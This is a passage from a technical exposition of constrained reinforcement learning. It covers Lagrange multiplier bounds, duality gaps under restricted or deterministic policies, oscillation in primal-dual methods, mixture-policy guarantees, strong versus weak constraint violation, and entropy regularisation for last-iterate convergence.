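R(d) = D(λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) − λ*(V_c(π̄) − d) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ξ.

Therefore

λ* ≤ (R(d) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

In the two-action problem with limit 1/2, the safe action earns 0 and leaves a margin of 1/2, so the bound is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1, which is exact. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ), which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99 and the margin ξ is 0.01. When there are several limits and one policy satisfies all of them with margin ξ, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers, as *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) shows.

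An algorithm can use the bound to restrict its search for the multiplier to a finite interval. Ding and colleagues let the multiplier range up to 2/((1 − γ)ξ), twice the bound, which helps them control violations. If a policy exceeds the limit by v, its reward can exceed the constrained optimum by at most λ*v. Subtracting a penalty of C ≥ 2λ* per unit of violation therefore puts the policy's penalized reward at least Cv/2 below that optimum. If an algorithm finds a policy whose penalized reward is at most δ below the optimum, the policy exceeds the limit by at most 2δ/C.

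The bound also tells a designer how much reward a safety buffer can cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) studies an agent that can't see the full state and acts on a finite stretch of its history instead. This approximation introduces an error of up to δ in expected cost, so the paper tightens the limit by δ to keep the policy feasible in the true problem. The resulting loss of reward is at most

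δ + 2δ/((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ)),

where ξ is the original margin. With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 0.21, out of a possible total of 10. If 2δ reaches ξ, the guarantee disappears.

### What a restricted policy class costs

So far the agent could choose any policy. A neural network with fixed architecture can represent only some of them, and the average of two occupancy measures may belong to a policy outside this class. Paternain and colleagues measure the restriction with a number ε. A class is ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy π_θ whose action probabilities satisfy

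Σ_a |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s,

with an integral in place of the sum if actions are continuous.

Small errors accumulate over a run, but only at a limited rate. Let e_t be the total difference between the two policies' distributions over state-action pairs at step t. The environment's transitions can't increase a difference that already exists, and each new choice of action adds at most ε. Hence e_t ≤ (t + 1)ε. The discounted average of these differences bounds the change in the occupancy measure:

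Σ |ν(s, a) − ν_θ(s, a)| ≤ (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t (t + 1) ε = ε/(1 − γ).

We divide by 1 − γ once more to convert shares of time into discounted totals. If rewards are at most B_r in size and costs at most B_c, replacing π with π_θ changes the expected reward by at most B_r ε/(1 − γ)² and the expected cost by at most B_c ε/(1 − γ)².

A bound on the gap follows. Tighten the limit by B_c ε/(1 − γ)², take the best policy for the tighter limit and replace it with its approximation from the class. The approximation satisfies the original limit. Its reward is lower than R(d) for two reasons, the tightening and the approximation, and together they cost at most

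(B_r + λ_ε B_c) · ε/(1 − γ)²,

where λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for the tighter limit. The dual value of the restricted problem lies between the best reward in the class and R(d), so the duality gap is no larger than this either. The argument requires the tighter problem to satisfy Slater's condition.

Paternain and colleagues state their bound with ε/(1 − γ) instead of ε/(1 − γ)² because a step in their proof omits the second division by 1 − γ. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) repeats the error. Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step until it stops, and every policy in its class has at least a 0.0005 probability of stopping at each step, so that ε = 0.001. With γ = 0.99 and no binding limit on cost, the best policy overall never stops and earns 100, while the best in the class earns about 95.3. The loss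 of 4.7 exceeds the printed bound of 0.1 but is within the corrected bound of 10.

The correction makes the requirement on a network much stricter. With γ = 0.99, rewards and costs of at most 1, and a multiplier of 1, ε must be at most 0.00005 to keep the bound on the loss below 1% of the maximum reward.

It is doubtful that a trained network satisfies the premise. Paternain and colleagues appeal to theorems that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but their definition also covers discontinuous policies. For example, a policy might always brake when an obstacle is closer than ten metres and never brake otherwise. A network of any size whose braking probability varies continuously with distance must differ greatly from this policy somewhere near ten metres. The argument above can still hold, because it only needs a good approximation to one policy, and errors in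 rarely visited states matter little.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge a more practical problem, which is that networks for continuous actions usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If the best policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean is centred on the obstacle. Even when a network could represent a good policy, training may not find it.

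Some applied work doesn't address these difficulties. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) asserts that deep networks can model any policy to a stated accuracy and concludes that the gap in its scheduling problem is approximately zero. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) instead keeps a separate error term for what the policy class can't represent. This term vanishes for complete classes, such as a table with a parameter for every state-action pair, but further optimisation can't remove it for a restricted class.

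Paternain and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an agent on a grid had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used a bridge that the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the agent had separate parameters for every cell and they solved the MDP exactly at each price, the duality gap vanished. When they made the agent treat blocks of neighbouring cells as one state, the gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with very large blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. These results agree with the theory, although a grid is far simpler than the problems people use neural networks for.

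### Deterministic policies

If the policy must be deterministic, using a larger network doesn't remove that restriction. In the two-action problem, only p = 0 and p = 1 remain, and the best feasible reward is 0. The dual function doesn't change, because at every price one of these two policies maximises the Lagrangian. Its minimum is still 1/2, so the duality gap is 1/2.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its expected cost and expected reward. The Lagrangian is linear in these coordinates, so its maximum over a set of points equals its maximum over their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points. The dual function is therefore the same for a set of policies as for its hull. In the two-action problem, the deterministic policies give the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their hull is the segment between them, which contains the coin toss at (1/2, 1/2).

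In any finite problem, the points that randomised policies reach are the convex hull of the points that deterministic policies reach. The gap for deterministic policies is therefore the reward the designer gives up by forbidding randomness. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that this gap can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. In that article's left-right example, when the probability of starting on the left is just above 1/2, the optimal policy earns almost 1. The only feasible deterministic policy earns just under 1/2, which is the least any policy can earn.

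The same reasoning applies to a team of agents that each randomise independently. Suppose two agents each choose a risky or a safe action. The team gets reward 1 and cost 1 if both choose risky, no reward or cost if both choose safe, and cost 1 with no reward if they differ. The expected cost must be at most 1/2. With a shared coin, the agents can always match and earn an expected reward of 1/2. Without one, they do best when each chooses risky with probability about 0.29, which earns only about 0.09. The dual value is 1/2 in both cases, so the gap without the coin is about 0.41. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that such a gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy requires coordinated randomness, and gives an example with a gap of 3/4.

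A duality gap can also appear when the limit must hold under the worst of several possible environments, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows. The same can happen when a stationary policy must keep the probability of a violation below some level.

For deterministic policies, the gap is again zero in many continuous problems, as Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) show in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*. They assume that every individual state has probability zero, as Feinberg and colleagues did for their result on deterministic policies, and that some deterministic policy satisfies Slater's condition.

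The earlier proof doesn't carry over directly, because the average of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures may not belong to any deterministic policy. Rozada and colleagues need only the weaker fact that some deterministic policy has the averaged reward and the averaged cost. This follows from a result by Feinberg and Piunovskiy. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) proves that for every policy there is a deterministic stationary policy with the same expected totals. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

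Feinberg and Piunovskiy first show that a continuous path of deterministic policies connects any two deterministic policies. If there is only one total to match, it changes continuously along the path and so takes every value between those at the two ends. They extend this to several totals by induction. The two-action problem gives an example of such a path when an observed random number u replaces the coin. If the agent takes the risky action when u is below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 moves the policy's point along the whole segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

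Rozada and colleagues consider their assumption mild, since physical systems are usually subject to continuous noise. But it excludes some common models. A simulator without noise moves to a single next state with probability 1, and a model in which a crash always leads to the same "crashed" state gives that state positive probability. The theorem's deterministic policy may also depend on arbitrarily fine details of the state, and a network with limited precision may be unable to reproduce such a policy.

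## Why the right price does not settle the policy, and why gradient methods oscillate

Under strong duality, some price gives the Lagrangian the same maximum as the constrained problem, but an agent trained at that price may still exceed the limit. In the two-action problem, the right price is 1, and at that price the Lagrangian is the same for every p. Always taking the risky action therefore maximises it just as the coin toss does, even though the cost is twice the limit.

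### Ties at the right price

Let π* be an optimal policy for the constrained problem and λ* a price with D(λ*) = R(d). As in the argument for weak duality,

R(d) = V_r(π*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ D(λ*) = R(d).

All of these quantities must be equal, so π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. However, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ* need not solve the constrained problem. For any fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem requires randomness, this deterministic policy either breaks the limit or earns too little, yet at λ* it has the same Lagrangian value as π*. So does every weighted average of their occupancy measures, which gives infinitely many maximisers, most of which do not solve the constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can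 find the right multipliers and then simply solve the resulting MDP.

No price makes p = 1/2 the only best choice. At a price of 0.99 the agent always takes the risky action, and at 1.01 it never does.

The right price equals the slope of R. In the two-action problem, the slope is 1 for every limit between 0 and 1, so the same price is right for limits of 0.1 and 0.9, although the optimal policies are p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. In any finite problem, the graph of R consists of straight pieces, and all the limits inside one piece share a price, so the agent can't tell from the price alone which of those limits it has to meet.

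Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, including "always rock". But an opponent who can adapt will beat "always rock" every time, and only the uniform strategy cannot be exploited. Similarly, π* is the maximiser that still does well when the multiplier can change. If p stays at 1, raising the multiplier lowers the Lagrangian without limit, whereas at p = 1/2 changing the multiplier has no effect. The pair (p, λ) = (1/2, 1) is a saddle point, meaning that changing the policy alone cannot raise the Lagrangian and changing the multiplier alone cannot lower it.

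The right price determines the optimal policy when the Lagrangian at that price has only one maximiser. Suppose the agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a and cost a², and the limit is 1/4. The best feasible choice is a = 1/2. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian is a − a² + 1/4, which has its only maximum at a = 1/2. The maximum is unique because each extra unit of reward adds more cost than the one before. Choosing actions at random in a finite problem does not make the added cost rise in this way, because expected reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure.

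### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which every policy ties at the right prices. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂ on the next step. From R₁ it can stay or return to R₀, and the same holds for R₂. In the long run it must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. (To write the requirement for R₁ as a cost limit, give each step there a cost of −1 and require an average cost of at most −1/3.)

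Tossing a fair coin at every place solves the problem. A visit to R₁ or R₂ then lasts two steps on average, and every visit to R₀ lasts one, so the agent spends a third of its time in R₀. By symmetry, it spends a third in each of R₁ and R₂.

Suppose we replace the requirements with prices, so that each step in R₀ earns 1, each step in R₁ earns λ₁ and each step in R₂ earns λ₂. If both prices are below 1, the best the agent can do is alternate between R₀ and whichever of the other two has the higher price. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, it may divide its visits between R₁ and R₂, but it still spends half its time in R₀, so R₁ and R₂ cannot both get more than a quarter. If the higher price is above 1, the agent goes to the region with that price and stays there. If both prices are exactly 1, every step earns 1. These are the right prices in the sense of strong duality, but they don't determine what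 the agent should do, because every policy is optimal under them.

No reward that depends only on the current place and action can make the required behaviour the unique optimum. Any long-run behaviour in this problem is an average of four loops: staying in R₁, staying in R₂, alternating between R₀ and R₁, and alternating between R₀ and R₂. The coin-tossing agent spends some of its time on each. If a reward function makes that agent optimal, all four loops must have the same average reward, since otherwise the agent could gain by dropping the worst one, and so every policy is optimal. An agent with memory doesn't need the coin, because it can patrol in the fixed order R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. A reward that also depended on its position in the patrol could make this behaviour the unique optimum.

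Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. The argument about deterministic optima supports this expectation, since a constrained problem with no deterministic solution always has a tie at the right price.

### Gradient steps on both variables

In practice an algorithm must find the price and the policy together. The basic primal-dual method takes a gradient step that raises the Lagrangian by changing the policy and, at the same time, a gradient step that lowers it by changing the multiplier. With step size η, the updates in the two-action problem are

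p ← p + η(1 − λ),

λ ← λ + η(p − 1/2),

where both right-hand sides use the old values. The algorithm also keeps p between 0 and 1 and λ at or above 0. The price rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it, which sounds as if it should work.

If p and λ both start low, the low price makes p rise. When p passes 1/2, λ starts to rise too, but p keeps rising until λ reaches 1. The price continues to rise while p is above the limit, so it peaks when p falls back to 1/2. The policy is then right, but the price is much too high, so p falls well below 1/2 and the same thing happens in reverse. The price therefore lags p by a quarter of a cycle.

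To make this exact, let x = p − 1/2 and y = λ − 1 be the distances from the saddle point. The updates become x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx, and after one step the squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step thus multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), so the point (p, λ) spirals outwards. With infinitely small steps, it would circle the solution at a constant distance.

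A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but does not stop it. For example, a run that starts at p = 0.6 and λ = 1 is 0.1 away from the solution. With η = 0.1, one turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%, and p hits 0 or 1 after about 340 steps. With η = 0.01, a turn takes about 630 steps and increases the distance by 3%, but p still hits 0 or 1 after about 32,000 steps.

The boundary stops the spiral from growing. Once p reaches 1, it stays there until λ rises past 1. The algorithm then leaves the boundary very near the point (1, 1), at a distance of 1/2 from the solution. If the steps are small, the algorithm settles into a loop on which p goes from 1 to 0 and back while λ moves between about 1/2 and 3/2. The policies on half of this loop break the limit.

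Several obvious changes to the method don't stop the cycling. If the policy and the multiplier have different step sizes η₁ and η₂, the circle becomes an ellipse on which x²/η₁ + y²/η₂ is constant for infinitely small steps. Each finite step multiplies this quantity by 1 + η₁η₂. If the algorithm updates p first and then uses the new p to update λ, the outward drift disappears, but x² − ηxy + y² stays constant and the algorithm gets no closer to the solution. A softmax policy, which gives each action a score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score, doesn't help either. With two actions, it reduces to the logistic function used earlier. When the score for the risky action rises at the rate 1 − λ, small steps keep (λ − 1)² − ln(p(1 − p)) constant, so the path is again a closed loop around (1/2, 1).

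Gradient methods oscillate in the two-action problem because the Lagrangian has no curvature in p, meaning that its second derivative with respect to p is zero. In the example with reward a and cost a², the second derivative with respect to a is −2λ, which damps the oscillation near the solution so that both variables converge. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) had already pointed out that the first-order primal-dual method needs a Lagrangian that is locally convex at the optimum for a minimisation problem, or locally concave for a maximisation problem. The paper's numerical examples show that this condition seldom holds in Markov decision problems.

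The size of the oscillation depends on the limit. If the limit in the two-action problem is 0.02, the solution is (0.02, 1). A point that leaves the boundary p = 0 is then only 0.02 away from the solution, so p moves between 0 and about 0.04. In general, p swings to each side of the solution by about the distance from the limit to the nearer end of the range. *ReLOAD* (2023) reports the same pattern in practice. Limits close to the lowest or highest possible value don't often cause oscillations, and the appendix suggests informally that this is because one of the two objectives then dominates and the problem is nearly an ordinary MDP. Intermediate limits do cause oscillations, and a designer who needs a real trade-off between reward and cost will usually choose an intermediate limit.

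### Solving the problem afresh at every price

The dual method solves the MDP completely each time the price changes, instead of taking small policy steps. This amounts to minimising the dual function D. Because D is convex, the price converges with suitable step sizes, but the policy may not.

In the two-action problem, when the price λ is below 1, the best response is p = 1, so λ rises by η/2. When λ is above 1, the best response is p = 0, so λ falls by η/2. With η = 0.3 and λ = 0 at the start, the price climbs in steps of 0.15 until it reaches 1.05. It then alternates between 0.9 and 1.05 forever, while the policy alternates between always and never taking the risky action. A smaller η keeps the price closer to 1, but p still jumps between 0 and 1.

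Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed these jumps in the monitoring problem. They updated the prices every ten steps and followed a policy that was optimal for the current prices. At R₁, the probability of staying jumped between 0 and 1. The share of time in R₁ was not a third in any of the ten-step periods they plot, but it averaged exactly a third over the whole simulation.

They also ran the primal-dual method, which improved the policy by one gradient step at a time, for 400,000 updates. It switched between the same extremes, but with a delay. In one switch, λ₁ passed 1 at about update 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000 because the agent first had to unlearn its old behaviour. The requirement for R₁ remained unmet during the delay, so λ₁ rose higher than it had with the optimal policies. The primal-dual method therefore had larger temporary violations than the method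 that switched immediately between optimal policies, although both met the requirements on average.

### Which variable to slow down

Many algorithms update one variable much more slowly than the other to prevent oscillation. In a two-timescale method, both step sizes shrink during training, and the ratio of the slow variable's step size to the fast variable's shrinks towards zero. The slow variable therefore changes so gradually that the fast one has, in effect, always finished adjusting to it.

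Szepesvári argues that the policy should be updated slowly and the multiplier λ quickly. If the multiplier always had time to adjust, the policy would in effect climb min_λ L(p, λ). When p is below 1/2, λ drops towards 0 and p rises; when p is above 1/2, λ rises until p falls back. The policy therefore settles at the limit of 1/2. If the policy is updated quickly and the multiplier slowly, the policy has time to reach its best response to each λ, and those best responses are the extremes 0 and 1.

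Szepesvári tested both arrangements on the problem that the two-action problem comes from, without noise and with step sizes of 1/k and 1/√k at update k. When the policy took the smaller steps, it converged to its optimal value of 1/2, but the multiplier didn't converge. When the multiplier took the smaller steps, it converged to its optimal value, but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He concludes that slowing down the multiplier "just cannot work", though nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that use two timescales do this.

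That verdict holds whenever the solution has to randomise and nothing has been added to break the tie between maximising policies. It is too strong in general, because a slow multiplier works when the Lagrangian has a unique maximiser, which the policy follows as the multiplier settles.

The ellipse from earlier explains the simulation and shows how slow the better arrangement is. On the ellipse, the swings of p and λ are in the ratio √η₁ to √η₂, which is k^(−1/4) when the step sizes are η₁ = 1/k for the policy and η₂ = 1/√k for the multiplier. The multiplier can't fall below 0, which keeps its swings to about 1 on either side of the solution, so the swings of p are at most about k^(−1/4). This bound is 0.1 after 10,000 updates and 0.01 after 100 million. If we exchange the step sizes, p swings across its full range and the swings of λ shrink instead.

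The slow convergence in such a simple example worried Szepesvári. The theorem that motivates his arrangement requires the best multiplier to vary smoothly with the policy, but in this example it jumps from 0 to infinity as p passes 1/2. He had not seen a complete analysis and listed a proof as an open problem.

### What the classical guarantees cover

Despite the oscillation, primal-dual methods have convergence theorems, and these theorems are correct. They concern the average over training. The reason is easiest to see in the multiplier update. If λ starts at 0 and has no upper cap, each update raises it by at least η(V_c(π_t) − d), where π_t is the policy at step t. (It is "at least" because the algorithm replaces negative values of λ with 0.) Adding up T updates and dividing by ηT gives

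average of V_c(π_t) − d ≤ λ_T / (ηT).

The multiplier accumulates past violations, so as long as it stays bounded, the average violation must shrink to zero, even if the individual policies keep swinging widely. On the loop in the two-action problem, λ never goes much above 3/2, so with a step size of 0.1 the average excess after T steps is at most about 15/T.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved the first result of this kind for discounted CMDPs that gives a rate of convergence to the global optimum. Earlier theorems either gave no rate or guaranteed only convergence to locally optimal or stationary policies. Their method uses the natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than the parameters. For a softmax policy with a score for every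 state and action, the step multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a constant times the action's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The advantage, computed with reward r − λc, is how much the action's expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state.

Suppose rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, some policy satisfies the limit with margin ξ, and the algorithm can compute gradients exactly. After T steps, Ding and colleagues show that

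average of R(d) − V_r(π_t) ≤ 4 / ((1 − γ)² √T),

and that the average of V_c(π_t) − d is at most (1/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T). The bounds don't depend on the number of states or actions, which is remarkable for a problem that isn't concave in the policy. In the extended version of the paper, Ding and colleagues revise the constants to 7 in place of 4 and 2/ξ + 4ξ in place of 1/ξ + 4ξ. With γ = 0.9, the total reward can be at most 10, and the revised bound guarantees an average shortfall of 0.1 after 49 million steps. This is a worst case.

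The results for other policies are weaker or carry an extra error term. With the ordinary gradient, the extended version proves a rate of only 1/T^(1/4), with a constant that grows with the numbers of states and actions. This result also requires a starting policy that already earns at least as much as the constrained optimum. For general policy classes such as neural networks, the 2020 paper had a rate of 1/√T for reward and 1/T^(1/4) for the violation. The extended version improves the violation rate to 1/√T, up to an error for what the class can't represent. When the algorithm has to estimate gradients from sampled runs, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs to reach an accuracy of ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

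These bounds apply to a mixture policy, not to the algorithm's final policy. The mixture policy draws one of the T policies at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. Its expected reward and cost are therefore the averages over the T policies, which are the quantities in the theorem.

Suppose training produces four policies for the two-action problem, with p = 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mixture has an expected cost of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.5, so it meets the limit exactly, but the first two policies exceed the limit by 0.4 and 0.2. If training stops at p = 0.9 and the designer deploys that policy, the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

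The mixture is a valid solution to the problem as stated. In the two-action problem, drawing p = 0 or p = 1 with equal probability is the same as tossing the coin. The mixture is harder to defend when each run is long. If a company permanently assigns each car in a fleet one of the saved policies, the fleet may meet a limit on the average number of collisions while half of the cars remain above it.

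The mixture is also awkward to store, since the designer has to keep every policy from training. This is impractical for neural networks, and averaging their weights doesn't average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose averaging the policies and drawing actions from the result, but if this means averaging the action probabilities in each state, it fails in their own monitoring problem. To give each place a third of the time while treating R₁ and R₂ alike, the algorithm must spend two thirds of training on policies that alternate with R₀, a sixth on "stay in R₁" and a sixth on "stay in R₂". The average probability of staying in R₁ is then 1/6, instead of the 1/2 that the solution requires, and the agent spends only 3/11 of its time there, or about 27%. In a finite problem with known transition probabilities, averaging the occupancy measures gives a correct single policy, but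 this calculation is infeasible in large problems.

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed earlier guarantees and found that most of those with a convergence rate apply to an average of values or a mixture of policies. The exceptions are for methods that add a term to make the solution unique and solve an MDP almost completely between changes of the multiplier. The older two-timescale results apply to the policy itself, but only in the limit of infinite training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues note that the policy can therefore still oscillate over any finite period, and that these methods are hard to tune because they are sensitive to step sizes.

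### Weak and strong violation

If training takes place in a simulator, a bad policy halfway through does no harm. An agent that learns in the real world incurs the cost of every policy it tries. There are two ways of adding up the damage over K episodes, in which the agent follows the policies π₁, …, π_K:

weak violation = Σ (V_c(π_k) − d),

strong violation = Σ max(V_c(π_k) − d, 0).

An episode below the limit cancels one above it in the weak sum but not in the strong sum. With several limits, we take the largest of the sums. Both kinds of sum also exist for reward, where the terms are R(d) − V_r(π_k) and the sum is usually called regret. Cancellation matters there too, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than R(d) and offset the poor reward of an overly cautious one.

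An algorithm that alternates between p = 1 and p = 0 has zero weak violation after any even number of episodes. Its strong violation after 1,000 episodes is 250, because it exceeds the limit by 1/2 in 500 of them. On the smooth loop, the positive part of the excess averages 1/(2π) per episode, so the strong violation after 1,000 episodes is about 159. In both cases, the strong violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

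Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, use driving to explain why the weak sum is usually the wrong one. A car can't make up for past crashes by driving with excessive care later. The weak sum may be fine for other constraints, such as a data centre's monthly electricity budget, where saving power on one day can offset heavy use on another.

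A bound on the strong violation limits how often serious violations happen. If the strong violation is at most B, at most B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For example, if the strong violation after K episodes is √K, at most 10,000 of the first million episodes (1%) exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound on the weak violation gives no such guarantee. Even a bound on the strong violation allows some violations. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains that an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't learn that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once.

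The distinction became prominent through work by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta in 2020. According to Stradi and colleagues, the 2020 algorithms based on linear programming had a strong violation on the order of √K, but the primal-dual ones, which need less computation, had only a weak bound of that order. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a primal-dual method could do better. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the gap to the oscillation itself rather than to a loose proof, because oscillation keeps the individual policies from being even approximately feasible. Later methods close the gap by changing the updates.

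Müller and colleagues checked whether this also happens outside hand-made examples. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and ran the standard primal-dual algorithm while it learned the transition probabilities. The algorithm kept violating the limit throughout the run, although its average error shrank. It scored better on the weak measure than their modified version, which converged. A larger learning rate sped up the oscillations and a smaller one slowed them, but neither changed their size, as in the two-action problem.

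The problem was only partly random, because Müller and colleagues constructed the constraint to conflict with the reward. They did this because when reward and cost are drawn independently, a limit is usually easy to satisfy without giving up much reward, and no oscillation appears. Their experiment shows that oscillation persists when reward and constraint conflict, but it doesn't measure how common such conflicts are in practice.

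## Methods whose final policy converges

The basic primal-dual method circles the solution of the two-action problem because nothing damps its motion. Several newer methods add damping so that their final policy is itself close to optimal. Most of them improve the policy by gradient steps, and we have so far assumed that these steps can find the best policy for a fixed Lagrange multiplier. This assumption needs justification because the expected reward is not concave in the action probabilities.

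### Why gradient ascent works at a fixed price

At a fixed price the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Let π be its current policy, π′ the best policy at that price, and ν(s) and ν′(s) the shares of time they spend in state s. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of action a under π. A standard identity gives the gap in value V between the two policies:

V(π′) − V(π) = Σ_s ν′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

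The gradient of V tells us how much π could gain, to first order, by moving probability to the best action in every state. This gain is

G = Σ_s ν(s) max_a A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

The two sums differ mainly in their weights, ν′ and ν, so the gap is at most G times the largest ratio ν′(s)/ν(s), a property called gradient domination. If no small change in the action probabilities helps, G is zero and the policy is already optimal, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum.

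The argument fails if π never visits a state that π′ must visit to earn its reward. In the earlier example with two doors, one behind the other, the expected reward is γpq. At p = q = 0, both partial derivatives are zero because opening only one door earns nothing, although opening both would earn γ. If some runs start in front of the second door, the gradient for q is positive, and once q has risen, the gradient for p is positive too.

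The coverage assumption generalises this fix by requiring every state to have a positive starting probability. The ratio is then finite because ν(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), but it may be very large. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, it can be as high as 100,000.

The coverage assumption excludes any task that always begins in the same state, such as a delivery robot that leaves from its charging station. In an ordinary MDP, the designer could train from artificial starting states, but the optimal policy of a constrained problem depends on where runs start. Artificial starts can still help find the best policy for each value of the multiplier, but the designer must update the multiplier using constraint values measured from the real starting states.

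The natural policy gradient doesn't weight its steps by how often the agent visits a state. At the second door, opening has value 1 and not opening has value 0, so the method raises q however rarely the agent gets there. Some theorems can therefore drop the coverage assumption. They assume instead that the algorithm is given the action values in every state, which an agent learning from experience would have to visit those states to estimate.

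### Entropy regularisation

The simplest way to break the tie at the right price is to reward randomness slightly. For the two-action problem, the entropy of the policy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1/2. Let us change the limit to 0.3, since entropy alone would already favour the old answer of 1/2. Adding τH(p) to the Lagrangian, for some small τ, gives it a single maximiser at every price:

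p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, the agent chooses p = 0.3 when λ = 1 + 0.1 · ln(0.7/0.3), or about 1.085. The multiplier λ is above 1 because it must offset the entropy bonus, and it now determines the policy.

Entropy also damps the oscillation. If θ is the score of the risky action, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the natural policy gradient and the multiplier update are

θ ← (1 − ητ)θ + η(1 − λ),

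λ ← λ + η(p − 0.3).

The factor 1 − ητ damps the oscillation of p and λ. With η = τ = 0.1, they still circle the solution, but each turn takes about 137 steps and shrinks their distance from it by about 42%. The damping must outweigh the outward drift of the basic method, which near this solution requires τ > 0.21η. A smaller τ therefore requires smaller steps.

A smaller τ is desirable because the entropy bonus makes the policy more random than it should be. With A actions, entropy is at most ln A per step, so the optimal policy for the regularised problem can earn up to τ ln A/(1 − γ) less than the true optimal policy.

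In their 2023 paper on last iterates, Ding and colleagues also regularise the multiplier, by adding τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian that the multiplier minimises. This simplifies the proof of convergence but shifts the solution. The multiplier update becomes λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(p − 0.3), which stops changing λ only when p − 0.3 = τλ. In our example, p then settles at about 0.404 instead of 0.3. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, derive the general result that the regularised solution exceeds a binding limit by τ times its multiplier. The designer can compensate by tightening the limit, here to about 0.19. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable tightening makes the final policy satisfy the original limit.

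With τ of order ε² and a step size of order ε⁴, their method brings the final policy within ε of the optimal reward and of the limit after about 1/ε⁶ steps. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many steps.

### Solving the regularised problem at each price

The earlier dual method solved the MDP completely for each value of the multiplier λ, and its policy jumped between always and never taking the risky action. With entropy, the best response is a smooth function of λ, so it no longer jumps. Suppose we start from λ = 0 with τ = 0.1 and add 0.4 times the excess cost at each update. The first five updates bring λ to 0.28, 0.56, 0.83, 1.05 and 1.08, and after the sixth, the probability p of taking the risky action is 0.301.

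This approach, called dual descent, must solve an MDP almost exactly every time the Lagrange multiplier changes. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show that the agent can avoid most of this work by starting each time from its previous policy. If the multiplier changes slowly, so does the best response, and one natural gradient step is enough to keep up with it. After the last update, the algorithm takes a few more steps with the final multiplier and returns the resulting policy.

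Their sharpest result uses a step size at which the policy error is roughly squared at every step. The error here is the largest difference in log-probability between the current policy and the best response. After one step it is at most

(γ/(1 − γ)) · (old error + shift caused by the price change)².

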